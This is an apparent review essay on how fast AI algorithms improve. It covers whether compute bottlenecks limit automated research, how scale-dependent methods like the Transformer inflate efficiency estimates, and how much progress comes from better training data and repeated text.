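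How much this would slow research depends on how easily thinking can replace experiments. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) sets out the sceptics' calculation before arguing against it. If researchers and compute were about as hard to substitute for each other as workers and machines are in American manufacturing, an unlimited supply of AI researchers could make software progress only about 6 times as fast as today. Somewhat easier substitution raises the limit to 32 times, and a slight further easing raises it to about 100. Because the result is so sensitive to this assumption, it is not much use without data from AI research itself. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses data from four leading labs. Its baseline model indicated that labour can replace compute, but a second model,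 which allowed for the growing size of frontier experiments, indicated that it cannot.

One of Forethought's replies is that progress depends on how many experiments labs can run, not on how much compute they have, and that experiments need less compute as algorithms improve. A sceptic can answer that only experiments close to the size of the largest models count, and those don't need less compute. But training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments those chips could run has fallen over the past decade, and progress did not slow. This one trend is limited evidence that progress doesn't depend on the number of near-frontier experiments, since the experiments that labs did run were also getting bigger.

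The two sides' estimates are closer than their arguments suggest. Forethought estimates a 10 to 40 per cent chance that automated research would raise effective training compute at least 100,000-fold within a year, without new hardware. Ho, who leans towards thinking that compute bottlenecks are strong, puts the chance of software progress of that size at roughly 15 per cent.

The researcher Beren Millidge, whom both Ho and Cunningham and colleagues cite, argues that most algorithmic progress comes from better data. Estimates of how efficiently models learn from each example bear on whether this is true. If he is right, a shortage of chips matters less than the scale argument implies, and Ho wonders whether better practice environments alone could keep capability rising. But a fixed stock of data would then be far more damaging. Cunningham and colleagues think filtering pre-training text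 probably gives a one-time gain, but that AI systems might help produce data for later stages of training.

Each known line of improvement also seems to run into diminishing returns or a ceiling. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed by using the rest. Cunningham and colleagues describe a less obvious ceiling, which arises when AI can improve only part of the process. Suppose that two necessary steps each take 50 units of compute and that AI can reduce the compute needed for only one of them. Cutting that step's compute to a tenth reduces the total from 100 units to 55. Cutting it to zero would still leave 50 units, so the overall gain can never exceed twofold.

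*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* estimates that, apart from the Transformer with well-chosen settings, changes to the core learning algorithm have brought less than a tenfold gain since 2018, or about 30 per cent a year. It checks this against nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, and nanochat costs $73, roughly 600 times less. The post tentatively attributes 6x of this reduction to cheaper hardware, 8x to better data, 5x to learning algorithms and 2.5x to tuning the software to the chips.

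On those figures, software and data together improved about 1.9x a year over the seven years, and software without better data only about 1.4x. Both are well below the usual estimates, though GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, so any gains that appear only at scale wouldn't show up. The breakdown is also a guess, and the post's author admits to writing it quickly and having no experience training language models. Any ceiling on known methods also wouldn't apply to methods that nobody has invented yet. The same author expects a different kind of AI to eventually replace language models and to need very little compute.

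### Two toy models

An appendix to Cunningham and colleagues' paper reduces much of this dispute to two formulas. In both, C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. The conventional formula is

C = A × T

The right-hand side is effective compute, so better algorithms can replace physical compute without limit. The alternative is a deliberately extreme case in which algorithms help only if there is enough compute to use them:

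C = min(A, T) × T

The term min(A, T) is the smaller of A and T. Once A exceeds T, capability stays at T × T, however good the algorithms become. The table compares the formulas in arbitrary units.

| A | T | C = A × T | C = min(A, T) × T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 10,000 |

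In the first two rows, algorithms and compute grow together and the formulas agree. If both had always grown at the same pace, past progress would therefore fit either formula. The formulas give different results once A is larger than T, as in the last three rows. If compute stays at 10 while A rises from 10 to 1,000, the conventional formula predicts a hundredfold gain, and the alternative predicts none.

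The alternative also shows how researchers could mistake the effect of compute for better algorithms. They usually can't observe A directly, so they calculate it as C divided by T. Suppose A stays at 1,000 while compute rises from 10 to 100. Under the second formula, capability rises from 100 to 10,000, so C divided by T rises from 10 to 100. The researchers would wrongly report that algorithms had become ten times better.

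Cunningham and colleagues think the experiments by Gundlach's team conclusively refute the conventional formula, whereas Ho finds them suggestive but too small to settle the matter. Rejecting the conventional formula doesn't establish the second formula, because algorithms could depend partly on scale. Improvements on fixed compute would then continue but be worth less than before.

### Whether research follows the available compute

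Cunningham and colleagues then offer a reply to their own alternative formula. Researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because compute was growing. A lab that expects ten times as many chips in a year or two has little reason to work on getting more out of small training runs. It also has little reason to look for methods that need far more compute than it will have, and it couldn't test them. Economists call this directed technical change, meaning that the direction of research depends on which inputs are plentiful. If compute stopped growing for a long time, labs or their AI systems might turn to methods that make better use of small runs.

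This would answer Ho's question to the optimists about why no one has found large gains at fixed compute if they are available. On this view, few people with large research budgets were looking. Forethought reports a similar idea from the economist Chad Jones, who suggests that extra workers soon run short of machines, but that firms eventually invent production methods that suit the workers and machines they have. Forethought thinks fast AI researchers could reorganise their work in days or weeks.

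Academic researchers have always had small compute budgets, and Cunningham and colleagues mention that academics already work to some extent on making better use of small runs. Some incentive to do this work therefore already existed, which is a reason for some caution. But academics lack the frontier labs' staff and private knowledge, so their record isn't a fair test of what a well-funded lab could do.

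Image recognition provides a little evidence about progress towards a fixed target. Davidson and Houlden compare an OpenAI estimate of the compute needed to reach one fixed level of performance on the ImageNet test with an Epoch AI estimate that did not hold the level fixed. Efficiency doubled every 16 months (about 1.7x a year) in the OpenAI estimate and every 9 months (about 2.5x a year) in the Epoch AI one. Progress at the fixed level was slower but still substantial, and it came when researchers could count on more compute. However, reaching an old score with less compute is easier than reaching a new one on the same chips, and ImageNet classifiers are much simpler than the systems that labs now want to improve.

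## How much past algorithmic progress depended on scale

Published estimates of algorithmic progress in language models mostly range from about 2x to 20x a year. Most compare models that different labs released in different years, while compute was also growing, so researchers have to work out how much of each improvement came from better methods and how much from larger training runs. Experiments from 2025 suggest that these two contributions are not fully separable, because the most valuable change in method produced larger gains in larger runs.

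### How researchers estimate the rate

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, produced the figure that later work usually starts from. They collected results for about 230 models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a version of the scaling law in which methods improve steadily with time:

L = A/(N × e^(gY))^a + B/(D × e^(hY))^b

Y is the number of years since a reference date, and g and h are the yearly growth rates of parameter efficiency and data efficiency. The formula leaves out E, the loss of an ideal model, because the data were too poor to estimate it. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so compute efficiency grows at the rate g + h. In the preferred fit, the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, so compute efficiency grew about 2.7x a year, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.8x to 6.3x.

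Extending the trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a total gain of about 22,000x, but the data include no direct observation of a gain of even 10,000x. The formula also assumes that a new method helps small and large runs by the same factor. The team tried alternatives in which the exponents a and b changed over time, so that the gain could vary with scale. These predicted the results almost as well, so the historical record couldn't settle whether progress depended on scale.

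A later estimate uses benchmark scores instead of loss. Most benchmarks are informative for only a year or two before the best models get nearly everything right. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, using the models that took several tests to put all the tests on one scale. Each model gets a capability number C, which they relate to its training compute F:

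C = k × ln(F) + b

Here k is the capability gained from more compute, and b reflects the quality of the methods. The estimate of k comes from three families of Llama models, because Meta trained each family in several sizes with the same recipe. The average k was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Matching a year's improvement with compute alone would take e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6 times as much compute, which gives the estimate of 6x a year.

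Each Llama family contains only four models, and the estimate is very sensitive to k. Llama 2 implies 4x a year and Llama 3.1 implies 20x, with a full range of 1x to 50x across the three families. If the central estimate is right, frontier capability would still have risen by about 0.3 units a year on fixed compute, more than half of the actual 0.55. But this again assumes that k is the same for old and new methods, which the team didn't have enough data to test.

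One way to estimate algorithmic progress is to pick a level of capability and track how much compute the models that reach it use, which avoids most of the statistics. Aaron Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), did this for many levels. According to Anson Ho's survey for Epoch AI, Scher's median estimate was 16x a year, and his overall guess was 20x, with an 80 per cent interval of 2x to 200x. Each trend line has only a handful of points, and a trend based on so few models can be misleading. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute, and a fivefold gain every month would compound to 5^12, or about 244 million, in a year.

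| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Compute needed for a given loss on text | 2.7x | 1.8x to 6.3x |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Compute needed for a given capability, among the most capable models | 6x | 1x to 50x |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | The same, among models with the most efficient methods | 9x | 3x to 40x |
| Scher, 2025 | Fall in compute at fixed capability levels | 16x (median) | 2x to 200x around his guess of 20x |
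| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | Statistical model, mostly pre-training | 3x | 2x to 40x |

The benchmark estimates may be higher partly because they include some improvements made after pre-training, which the 2024 estimate excludes by design. Labs also work hard on the skills that benchmarks test, which could make progress look faster than it is on other skills.

### Labs choose how much compute to use

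These estimates also have a problem that data on more models wouldn't solve. A lab usually knows from small experiments how good its methods are before it decides how large a model to train. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) shows how this can distort the 2024 estimate, which assumes that every lab has equally good methods in any given year.

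If the labs with the best methods also have the largest datasets, the statistical model will count some of the gains from methods as gains from data, and so underestimate algorithmic progress. If labs with better methods use less data, because they can beat their competitors without it, the model will overestimate algorithmic progress. In a simulation with true progress of 45 per cent a year, Whitfill got an estimate of 16.5 per cent when the correlation between better methods and more data was 0.5, and 93 per cent when it was −0.5.

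Some evidence suggests that the estimate of yearly progress is too high. Controlled experiments put the data exponent b at about 0.37, while the 2024 fit gave about 0.04. The calculation of yearly progress divides by this exponent, so an exponent nine times too small makes the growth rate nine times too high. If that applied to the whole estimate, 2.7x a year would shrink to about 1.12x. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, since the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attributed the difference to the size of the models in their data.

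Whitfill's recommended remedy is to run experiments in which the researchers set the compute and the methods themselves.

### What happens when researchers retrain old models

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, ran experiments of this kind. They started with ablations on a modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replacing one component at a time with an older version and measuring how much more compute the model then needed.

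Most changes gave a gain of less than 2x. The largest of these, 1.87x, came from normalising the signals entering each layer instead of those leaving it. The AdamW training algorithm gave a 1.67x gain over plain gradient descent, rotary position encoding (a way of representing word order) gave 1.44x, and a newer activation function gave 1.17x. Changing the learning-rate schedule made less than 5 per cent difference.

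The gains also didn't multiply. Based on the separate tests, reverting four components together should have made a 3.55x difference, but the measured difference was 1.33x. Gundlach's team also compared the modern Transformer with a long short-term memory network (LSTM), the dominant kind of language model before the Transformer appeared in 2017. Multiplying all the separate gains predicts 21.7x, but the measured gain was 7.9x. The team compares this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The car would run worse than the original Model T because its other parts don't suit the engine, so the test would exaggerate how much engines have improved. The exact shortfall depends on how it is measured. Using individual training runs instead of lines fitted through many runs gives 2.7x and 5.9x, which are still well below the predictions.

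The total at this small scale is about 76x, even including generous estimates from other studies for better data, better tokenizers (which split text into tokens) and mixture-of-experts models (which use only part of the network for each token). The 22,000x figure is nearly 300 times larger.

To see whether scale explained the gap, the team trained Transformers and LSTMs of many sizes and fitted a line to the best results at each level of compute. With C now standing for compute, and 1.9 for the loss that no model can avoid, the fits were:

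Transformer: L − 1.9 = 86.2 / C^0.093

LSTM: L − 1.9 = 39.7 / C^0.067

The Transformer's compute advantage over the LSTM grows with scale because the Transformer's exponent is larger. If the exponents were equal, the Transformer would need the same fraction of the LSTM's compute at every scale. Instead, the advantage is proportional to the Transformer's compute raised to the power (0.093/0.067) − 1, or about 0.39, so each tenfold increase in that compute makes the advantage about 2.4 times as large. In the experiments, it rose from 7.9x at a loss of 5.3 to 29x at a loss of 4.4.

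A Transformer with its post-2017 components reverted had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern version's, so the team treats those later changes as independent of scale. This is only approximately right, because the small difference in exponents would add a factor of about 1.7 if compute grew another 100,000-fold.

The other scale-dependent change was in how developers divided compute between model size and data. Under a 2020 rule from Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, a lab with ten times the compute would use 5.4 times as many parameters but only 1.9 times as much data. The Chinchilla work of 2022 found that both should grow about equally. Gundlach's team calculated from a formula, without training any models, that switching to the Chinchilla rule improves compute efficiency by only about 1.2x at 10^20 FLOP but by 3.7x at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP.

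They then extended all these results to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a notable model's training run in 2023:

| Change | Gain | Share of the total, on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer, under Kaplan's rule | 352x | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7x | 16% |
| Changes that don't depend on scale | 2.6x | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360x | 100% |

The shares are calculated using logarithms because the gains multiply. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88 per cent of the total gain of 3,360x, which is equivalent to about 2.1x a year from 2012 to 2023. That total is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000x. Better data, tokenizers and many small improvements might explain the difference, or the extrapolation might be wrong.

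### How far to trust the extrapolation

The largest Transformer in these experiments had about 29 million parameters, and the largest LSTM about 20.5 million. At 40 tokens per parameter, the largest run would have used roughly 2 × 10^17 FLOP, so the runs in the table above are about 65,000 times as large as any the team carried out. The final experiments took three days on eight older Nvidia chips.

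Small errors in the exponents greatly change the total over that distance. If the gap between the Transformer and LSTM exponents were 25 per cent smaller or larger, with the lines still matching the results at 10^16 FLOP, the total would range from 485x to 35,860x. According to Ho's description for Epoch AI, an earlier version of the paper gave over 20,000x at 10^23 FLOP. The finding that scale-dependent changes account for most of the total is more robust, since it holds throughout the sensitivity tests.

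The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage because researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers, while Gundlach and colleagues found very little work on scaling LSTMs. Better settings at larger sizes might narrow the gap. The 3.7x estimate of the gain from the Chinchilla rule uses the originally published constants, which Besiroglu's team later found to be inaccurate.

There is good evidence that the Transformer's advantage grew across the tested range. The 3,360x figure is much less certain, and so is any yearly rate calculated from it.

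### The same models can show fast progress or none

If a method's advantage grows with compute, the measured rate of progress depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a lab that trains a larger mixture-of-experts Transformer each year without changing its methods. Its models become 63 per cent more efficient every year relative to LSTMs, because the Transformer's advantage grows with each larger run, but they are always twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers, so the lab shows no progress against that baseline.

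Suppose the advantage over an LSTM starts at 1,000x:

| Year | Gain over an LSTM | Gain over an ordinary Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000x | 2x |
| 1 | 1,630x | 2x |
| 2 | 2,657x | 2x |
| 3 | 4,331x | 2x |

Both columns are correct, but only the second is useful to a lab that already uses Transformers and wants to know whether its methods are improving. Any rise in the first column would also end if the lab stopped enlarging its training runs.

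The example assumes that mixture-of-experts models have a constant twofold advantage, a figure taken from other studies. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) estimate the advantage at 7x to 11x and think it grows with scale. Their upper figure comes from comparing DeepSeek-V3, which took 2.8 million chip-hours to train, with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 30.8 million and performed no better. They acknowledge that the two models differ in many other ways. If the advantage does grow with scale, the numbers in the second column would rise too, but the rise would still reflect larger training runs, not new methods.

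### Improvements that don't need large runs

Sanderson's team, at the University of Chicago, also asked whether language models would improve if compute stopped growing. They divided past advances into compute-dependent ones (their term for scale-dependent) and compute-independent ones. They classed the Transformer and sparse attention, which uses less compute, as compute-dependent. Estimates from the original papers put the gain from the Transformer at 20x to 50x and from sparse attention at about 5x to 7x. Rotary position encoding and layer normalisation, which they classed as compute-independent, gave gains of about 1.7x each.

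They tested several of these on GPT-2-style models of two sizes, with the following compute-equivalent gains:

| Change | Predicted type | About 50 million parameters | About 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67x | 0.93x |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52x | 0.96x |
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.84x | 1.42x |
| Rotary position encoding | Independent | 1.87x | 1.35x |
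| FlashAttention | Independent | 1.06x | 1.00x |
| The last three together | Independent | 3.48x | 1.80x |

As expected, the two compute-dependent methods made the smaller model worse and did little harm to the larger one. They may have done better than the table indicates, because at the larger size both reached a lower loss than the unmodified model within the same number of steps. By the paper's definition, that is a gain of at least 1x.

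Sanderson and colleagues conclude that progress could continue on frozen compute, since some improvements work at any scale. But the gains from the three such improvements they tested shrank as the models grew, and the combined gain fell by almost half. If that decline continued, the three would contribute almost nothing to a frontier model. Two model sizes aren't enough to establish a trend, though, and the team stopped training after 50,000 steps, when full training takes about 600,000. Some of the measured gain may come from faster learning at the start, which matters less in a full run.

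FlashAttention also produced a gain that a FLOP count would miss. It reorganises the calculation so that chips spend less time moving data, which cut the larger model's training time from 484 minutes to 320 without saving any FLOP. A lab with a fixed number of chips would still benefit from the faster training.

### What the published rates may be measuring

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes points out that three well-known estimates of this progress look almost identical: Epoch AI's halving time of eight months, Dario Amodei's guess of about 4x a year, and about 3x a year from another paper led by Gundlach. He argues that the agreement is a coincidence because the estimates measure different things.

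Byrnes thinks the Epoch AI figure mostly reflects the growing advantage of the Transformer and of Chinchilla's rule, as in Gundlach's experiments. He was puzzled that the first version of those experiments seemed to explain the whole figure while leaving out other useful advances, such as the techniques that made long context windows practical. The revised total resolves most of the puzzle, because the remaining factor of 6.5 could include such advances.

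Amodei's guess is harder to explain. Byrnes calculates that it implies a gain of at least 3,000x over seven years, even if progress was slower at first, but he can find less than 10x in the core learning algorithm since the Transformer. He suspects double counting. Suppose a lab uses 60 per cent of its chips' capacity, buys more chips, and drops to 40 per cent because the larger system is harder to coordinate. If engineers get it back to 60 per cent, the lab might record a 1.5x algorithmic gain. But the lab now has more chips and uses them as well as before, so an outside observer would already count the whole improvement as growth in compute.

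The figure could plausibly be too high for this reason, but Byrnes has no evidence that Amodei counts this way. Amodei can also see Anthropic's internal results. He has written that leading labs regularly find many gains of about 1.2x, some of about 2x and occasionally one of about 10x. If those figures are accurate and the gains combine well, the total gain could grow quickly. Gundlach's ablations give some reason to doubt that they do, though Sanderson's three changes together came close to the product of their separate gains.

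The third estimate is about the cost of running models of a given quality, not training them, and Byrnes accepts it.

Ho has a related doubt about his own best guess of 10x a year. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3's methods would be about a million times as efficient as those of GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, but the two models' designs don't look different enough for that. In his post for Epoch AI, he suggests that scale-dependence explains part of the discrepancy and better training data explains much of the rest.

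### Whether future gains will need growing compute

Gundlach and colleagues warn that limits on compute may substantially slow algorithmic progress. Their results support a narrower conclusion, because a method that needs a large training run doesn't necessarily need ever larger ones.

A lab that could already do training runs of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP in 2012, and never got more compute, would have gained the full 3,360x by 2023 if it had adopted each new method as it appeared. That is about 2.1x a year. It would have gained the full amount because the 3,360x figure compares methods at a single level of compute. A lab stuck at 10^16 FLOP would have gained only about 20x, or 1.3x a year. If compute stopped growing now, frontier labs would be much more like the first lab, because the largest known run is already tens of thousands of times larger than 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP.

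The harder question is whether labs would find the new methods. The Transformer was already 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM in tiny runs, so researchers with little compute could have noticed its advantage. But Kaplan's mistake made little difference in small runs, and correcting it took hundreds of training runs, many of them expensive. Some methods could even look worse than existing ones until a lab tried them at scale, as sparse attention did in Sanderson's smaller model. A lab with a fixed but very large stock of chips could still run such tests.

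Two past changes also provide very little evidence about the next one. Nearly three-quarters of the reconstructed gain came from a single invention, and the experiments don't show that a future architecture must depend on scale in the same way.

The ordinary improvements added little, which is more worrying for progress on fixed compute. Without the two large changes, the methods in Gundlach's reconstruction gained 2.6x between 2017 and 2023, or about 17 per cent a year. Unless better data or training after pre-training contributed much more, a lab with fixed compute would have had to depend on rare breakthroughs. The 17 per cent probably underestimates total progress, since it excludes data and any methods that labs kept secret.

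### Gains after pre-training, and what they cost to run

Reasoning models are the clearest example of a large gain that these experiments don't cover. Ho and Berg estimated a tenfold gain for early reasoning models in science and mathematics, but the gain is probably smaller for tasks where writing out intermediate steps doesn't help.

Reasoning also increases the compute needed for every answer. A hypothetical reasoning model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Matching it without reasoning would take ten times as much training compute, so reasoning saves about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP in training. The model without reasoning would have about 316 billion parameters if parameters and data grew by the same factor.

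Suppose the ordinary model answers in 500 tokens and the reasoning model in 10,000. Running a model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, so an answer takes about 3 × 10^14 FLOP from the ordinary model and 2 × 10^15 from the reasoning model. After about 6 billion answers, the extra compute used to run the reasoning model would cancel out all the compute saved in training. A popular chatbot could reach that number quickly, but a lab that wants to solve a few very hard problems would keep almost all of the saving.

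Reasoning models don't fully explain the recent speed-up in AI progress either. Ho and colleagues found that frontier progress, measured by their benchmark-based capability scores, nearly doubled in speed from April 2024, several months before the first reasoning models came out. The date is only suggestive, because their method detected a speed-up in 38 per cent of simulations that had none.

Gains from better reinforcement-learning algorithms may also depend on scale. Ho cites work by Khatri and colleagues in which such algorithms changed the slope of the training curve, much as the Transformer did in pre-training.

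Cheaper ways of running models can offset some of the cost of reasoning. Multi-query attention did nothing for training efficiency in Sanderson's tests, but in its inventor's original experiments it cut the time to generate a token from 46 microseconds to 3.8. Byrnes thinks running costs fall roughly threefold each year mainly because of distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Distillation would still work if compute stopped growing, but the small models wouldn't keep improving for long unless the large ones did too.

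## How much of the progress came from better data

Gundlach's team relied on other studies to estimate the contribution of better training data, so its own experiments don't measure it. In September 2026, Patel and Han published an experiment that varied the training text and the model recipe separately, and found that the text mattered more. If that is also true of frontier models, a lab with fixed compute could keep improving its models for as long as it found better data, but a shortage of new text would hurt it more than the term "algorithmic progress" suggests.

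### Old recipes on new text

Patel and Han chose one published model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2 and differ in architecture, training algorithm and settings. The oldest collection, OpenWebText, holds about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest, UltraFineWeb, comes from a far larger web scrape, filtered with much more sophisticated methods.

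They trained combinations of recipe and text collection at five compute budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP, mostly with at least three random seeds, and looked for the best model size at each budget. They measured performance by the average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice. Loss would have been a poor measure because each collection is a different text to predict. They then worked out how much less compute a newer recipe or collection needed to reach an older one's score.

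At 10^19 FLOP, six years of better text gave a 12.0x gain (about 1.51x a year), while six years of better recipes gave a 3.7x gain (about 1.24x a year).

The two gains don't multiply, though. Patel and Han put the improvement from changing both at 1.57x a year, or about 15x over six years, whereas multiplying the separate gains of 12.0x from the text and 3.7x from the recipe would give 44x. If the separate figures start from the 2019 combination, a lab that changed its text first would gain 12x from the text and only another 1.25x from the recipe, while a lab that changed its recipe first would gain 3.7x from the recipe and then about 4x from the text. Data contributes more in either order, but only slightly more when the recipe changes first.

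Some of the results also depend on the choice of test, so "better" data here partly means data that resembles the test. Models trained on the Pile, a collection that includes medical papers, computer code and patents, scored much worse than models trained on the older OpenWebText. Patel and Han think this is because the benchmarks consist of general questions in ordinary English, and training on patents does little to help with those.

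They warn against concluding that work on models mattered less. Much of that work made larger runs possible by keeping training stable and fitting it into memory, and small runs don't measure this benefit. The largest known training run used 50 million times as much compute as their largest budget. They also suspect that careful filtering helps small models most, because a large model has the capacity to also learn from mediocre text. Strict filtering at frontier scale could leave so little text that the model would have to train on it dozens of times.

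Larger scale could also change the result in the opposite direction. Under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10^19 FLOP trains a model with about 290 million parameters on 5.8 billion tokens, so even OpenWebText was big enough. A frontier lab would use up OpenWebText almost immediately, so the size of the newer collections, which the experiment hardly tested, would matter a great deal.

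Most of the collections are selections from the same archive, Common Crawl, and filtering a fixed archive can't keep improving the data indefinitely. Patel and Han didn't test synthetic text, the obvious way around this limit, or reinforcement learning, which they say produced many of the gains of the past two years. They credit Greenblatt with pointing out that automated researchers could speed up the search for better data, since much of that search consists of training models on different selections and comparing the scores.

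### Millidge's earlier argument

Beren Millidge had proposed almost the same experiment and predicted that data would matter more. He complains that forecasters credit algorithms with all the AI progress that compute doesn't explain. His main example is Alibaba's Qwen3, which has nearly the same architecture and training setup as Meta's older Llama 2 but is far more capable. He attributes the difference to Qwen3's training data, which includes large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and factual questions aimed at the skills that benchmarks measure. He guesses that Llama 2 would still do better on obscure forum posts from 2008, which nobody tests models on.

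He also cites the revenue of Scale AI and Surge AI, which pay people to write and label training examples. Each had revenue of around $1 billion when he wrote, and as far as he could tell, most of it came from the big AI labs.

Qwen3's dataset was larger as well as better chosen, so some of its lead in the comparison comes from ordinary scaling. Another objection, from a forum discussion of the essay, is that Gundlach's experiments seem to explain most of the measured progress without better data. But those experiments measured loss, and data aimed at particular skills could raise benchmark scores a lot while barely changing the loss on ordinary text. One of Gundlach's co-authors said in the discussion that the team wasn't trying to explain improvements in capability more broadly.

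Another commenter accepted much of Millidge's account but disputed his pessimism. The commenter argued that if labs can find a valuable skill that models lack, build training tasks for it and add them to the next run, they could repeat this until AI does most jobs, even if the models never learn efficiently. Millidge doubts this because having experts cover every human skill by hand would be slow and extremely expensive. He also takes the need for it as a sign that models lack some central ability to learn. Whether this would work depends largely on how far skills carry over to tasks the models weren't trained on, which outsiders can't easily measure because labs disclose little about their training data.

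### The million-fold gap

Patel had made a broader version of the argument in June 2026, in *The data black hole at the center of AI*. He isn't sure that models have become much better at learning from a given amount of data in recent years. He thinks they have mostly received more and better data.

Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or roughly 200 million words over 18 years at 16 waking hours a day. Frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. A model trained on 10 trillion tokens sees 50,000 times as much text as a person, and one trained on 200 trillion sees a million times as much, so Patel's "close to a million fold" applies only to models in the upper part of the range.

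Models also need more data than people do to learn skills after pre-training. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. Patel estimates that this practice plus 16 years of physical experience amounts to a thousandth or less of the data that Waymo and Tesla have needed. Labs rely on hundreds of experts to write examples and marking schemes for each new skill, whereas someone who already programs can learn another programming language with far less teaching.

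The scaling law suggests that the brain's size alone doesn't explain why people need so much less data than models. Larger models do need less data, and by Patel's figures the brain has about 20 times as many synapses as a frontier model has parameters. Chinchilla's predicted loss includes 0.0815 from its limited size and 0.0752 from its limited data. An infinitely large model would have no size term, so it could match Chinchilla with a data term of 0.1567, which takes about 190 billion tokens instead of 1.4 trillion. That is a reduction of about 7x (Patel, using the original constants, gets about 10x), but it is still nearly a thousand times what a person hears and reads. The formula describes models trained in the usual way, so it doesn't rule out size combined with a better way of learning.

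### Whether the comparison is fair

The forum post *dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that when people compare how much data humans and neural networks need to learn a task, they are comparing an experienced human with an untrained network. It describes a 2018 experiment in which Dubey and colleagues altered a simple platform game so that players could no longer recognise objects, and completion times rose from under 2 minutes to over 20. People had learned the original game quickly largely because they already knew about ladders, keys and spikes. On this view, a teenager's driving lessons build on nearly two decades of earlier learning, much as a short round of fine-tuning builds on pre-training.

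A commenter in the Hacker News thread *The sample efficiency black hole* (2026) makes the related point that the fair comparison is with in-context learning, where a trained model can pick up a pattern from one or a few examples. In *I agree with Dwarkesh that the million-fold sample efficiency gap is real*, O'Neill accepts Patel's figure but thinks it measures "the wrong loop".

Patel had anticipated some of this. Evolution can't have supplied the equivalent of a pre-trained model, he argues, because the human genome is about 3 gigabytes and a frontier model takes up terabytes. Nor does he think that sight and hearing make up the difference, since people born without one of them are just as intelligent. (He puts a childhood's sensory input at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens. The forum post thinks it plausibly matches or exceeds a frontier model's training data, which shows how uncertain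 the conversion is.)

Steven Byrnes, replying to the forum post, accepts that the driving comparison is uneven and proposes a fairer one, in which a general learning algorithm gets 18 years of video, books and virtual worlds, then 30 hours in a car. He says no existing algorithm could drive after that, or someone would have built self-driving cars that way. The post's author partly concedes this, but gives a 60 per cent chance that a much larger version of an existing game-playing system could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving.

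Byrnes's version is hard to dismiss. In-context learning doesn't fully answer it either, because it doesn't last.

The gap may matter less commercially. Patel says a lab can afford extremely inefficient training because it pays once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. He still expects the gap to matter in jobs that involve unfamiliar problems every day, including software engineering. He would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than when he wrote.

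### Reading the same text again

The simplest way to get more from a fixed amount of text is to train on it more than once, though each extra pass uses as much compute as the first. According to *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026), Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that repeating text for up to about four passes works almost as well as training on an equal amount of new text. Meaningful gains continue up to about 16 passes, and gains stop at around 40.

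Newer work finds that these limits vary with model size. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of models with up to 1 billion parameters and found that larger ones overfit sooner, meaning that they memorise the training text and get worse at predicting other text. After a certain number of passes, which depends on the amount of data, another pass makes the model worse, and the compute is better used on a larger model.

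Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, estimated how much new text repetition can replace. They modified the data term of the scaling law to

B/(D + ηD′)^b

where D is the new text, D′ is the repeated text, and η is the value of a repeated token compared with a new one. The value falls with each pass, so the total contribution levels off. Their fitted constants imply the following ceilings for models with 20 tokens of new text per parameter:

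| Model size | Most that unlimited repetition can add, as a multiple of the new text |
|---|---|
| 14 million | 19x |
| 600 million | 4x |
| 7 billion (extrapolated) | 1.5x |
| 70 billion (extrapolated) | 0.6x |

The largest model they trained had 600 million parameters. A model suited to the whole 300-trillion-token stock would be 25,000 times larger, and the formula predicts that repetition would add only about 6 per cent at that size. That figure deserves little trust, but the trend suggests that training on the world's text four times would help much less than having four times as much text.

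### Regularisation and ensembles

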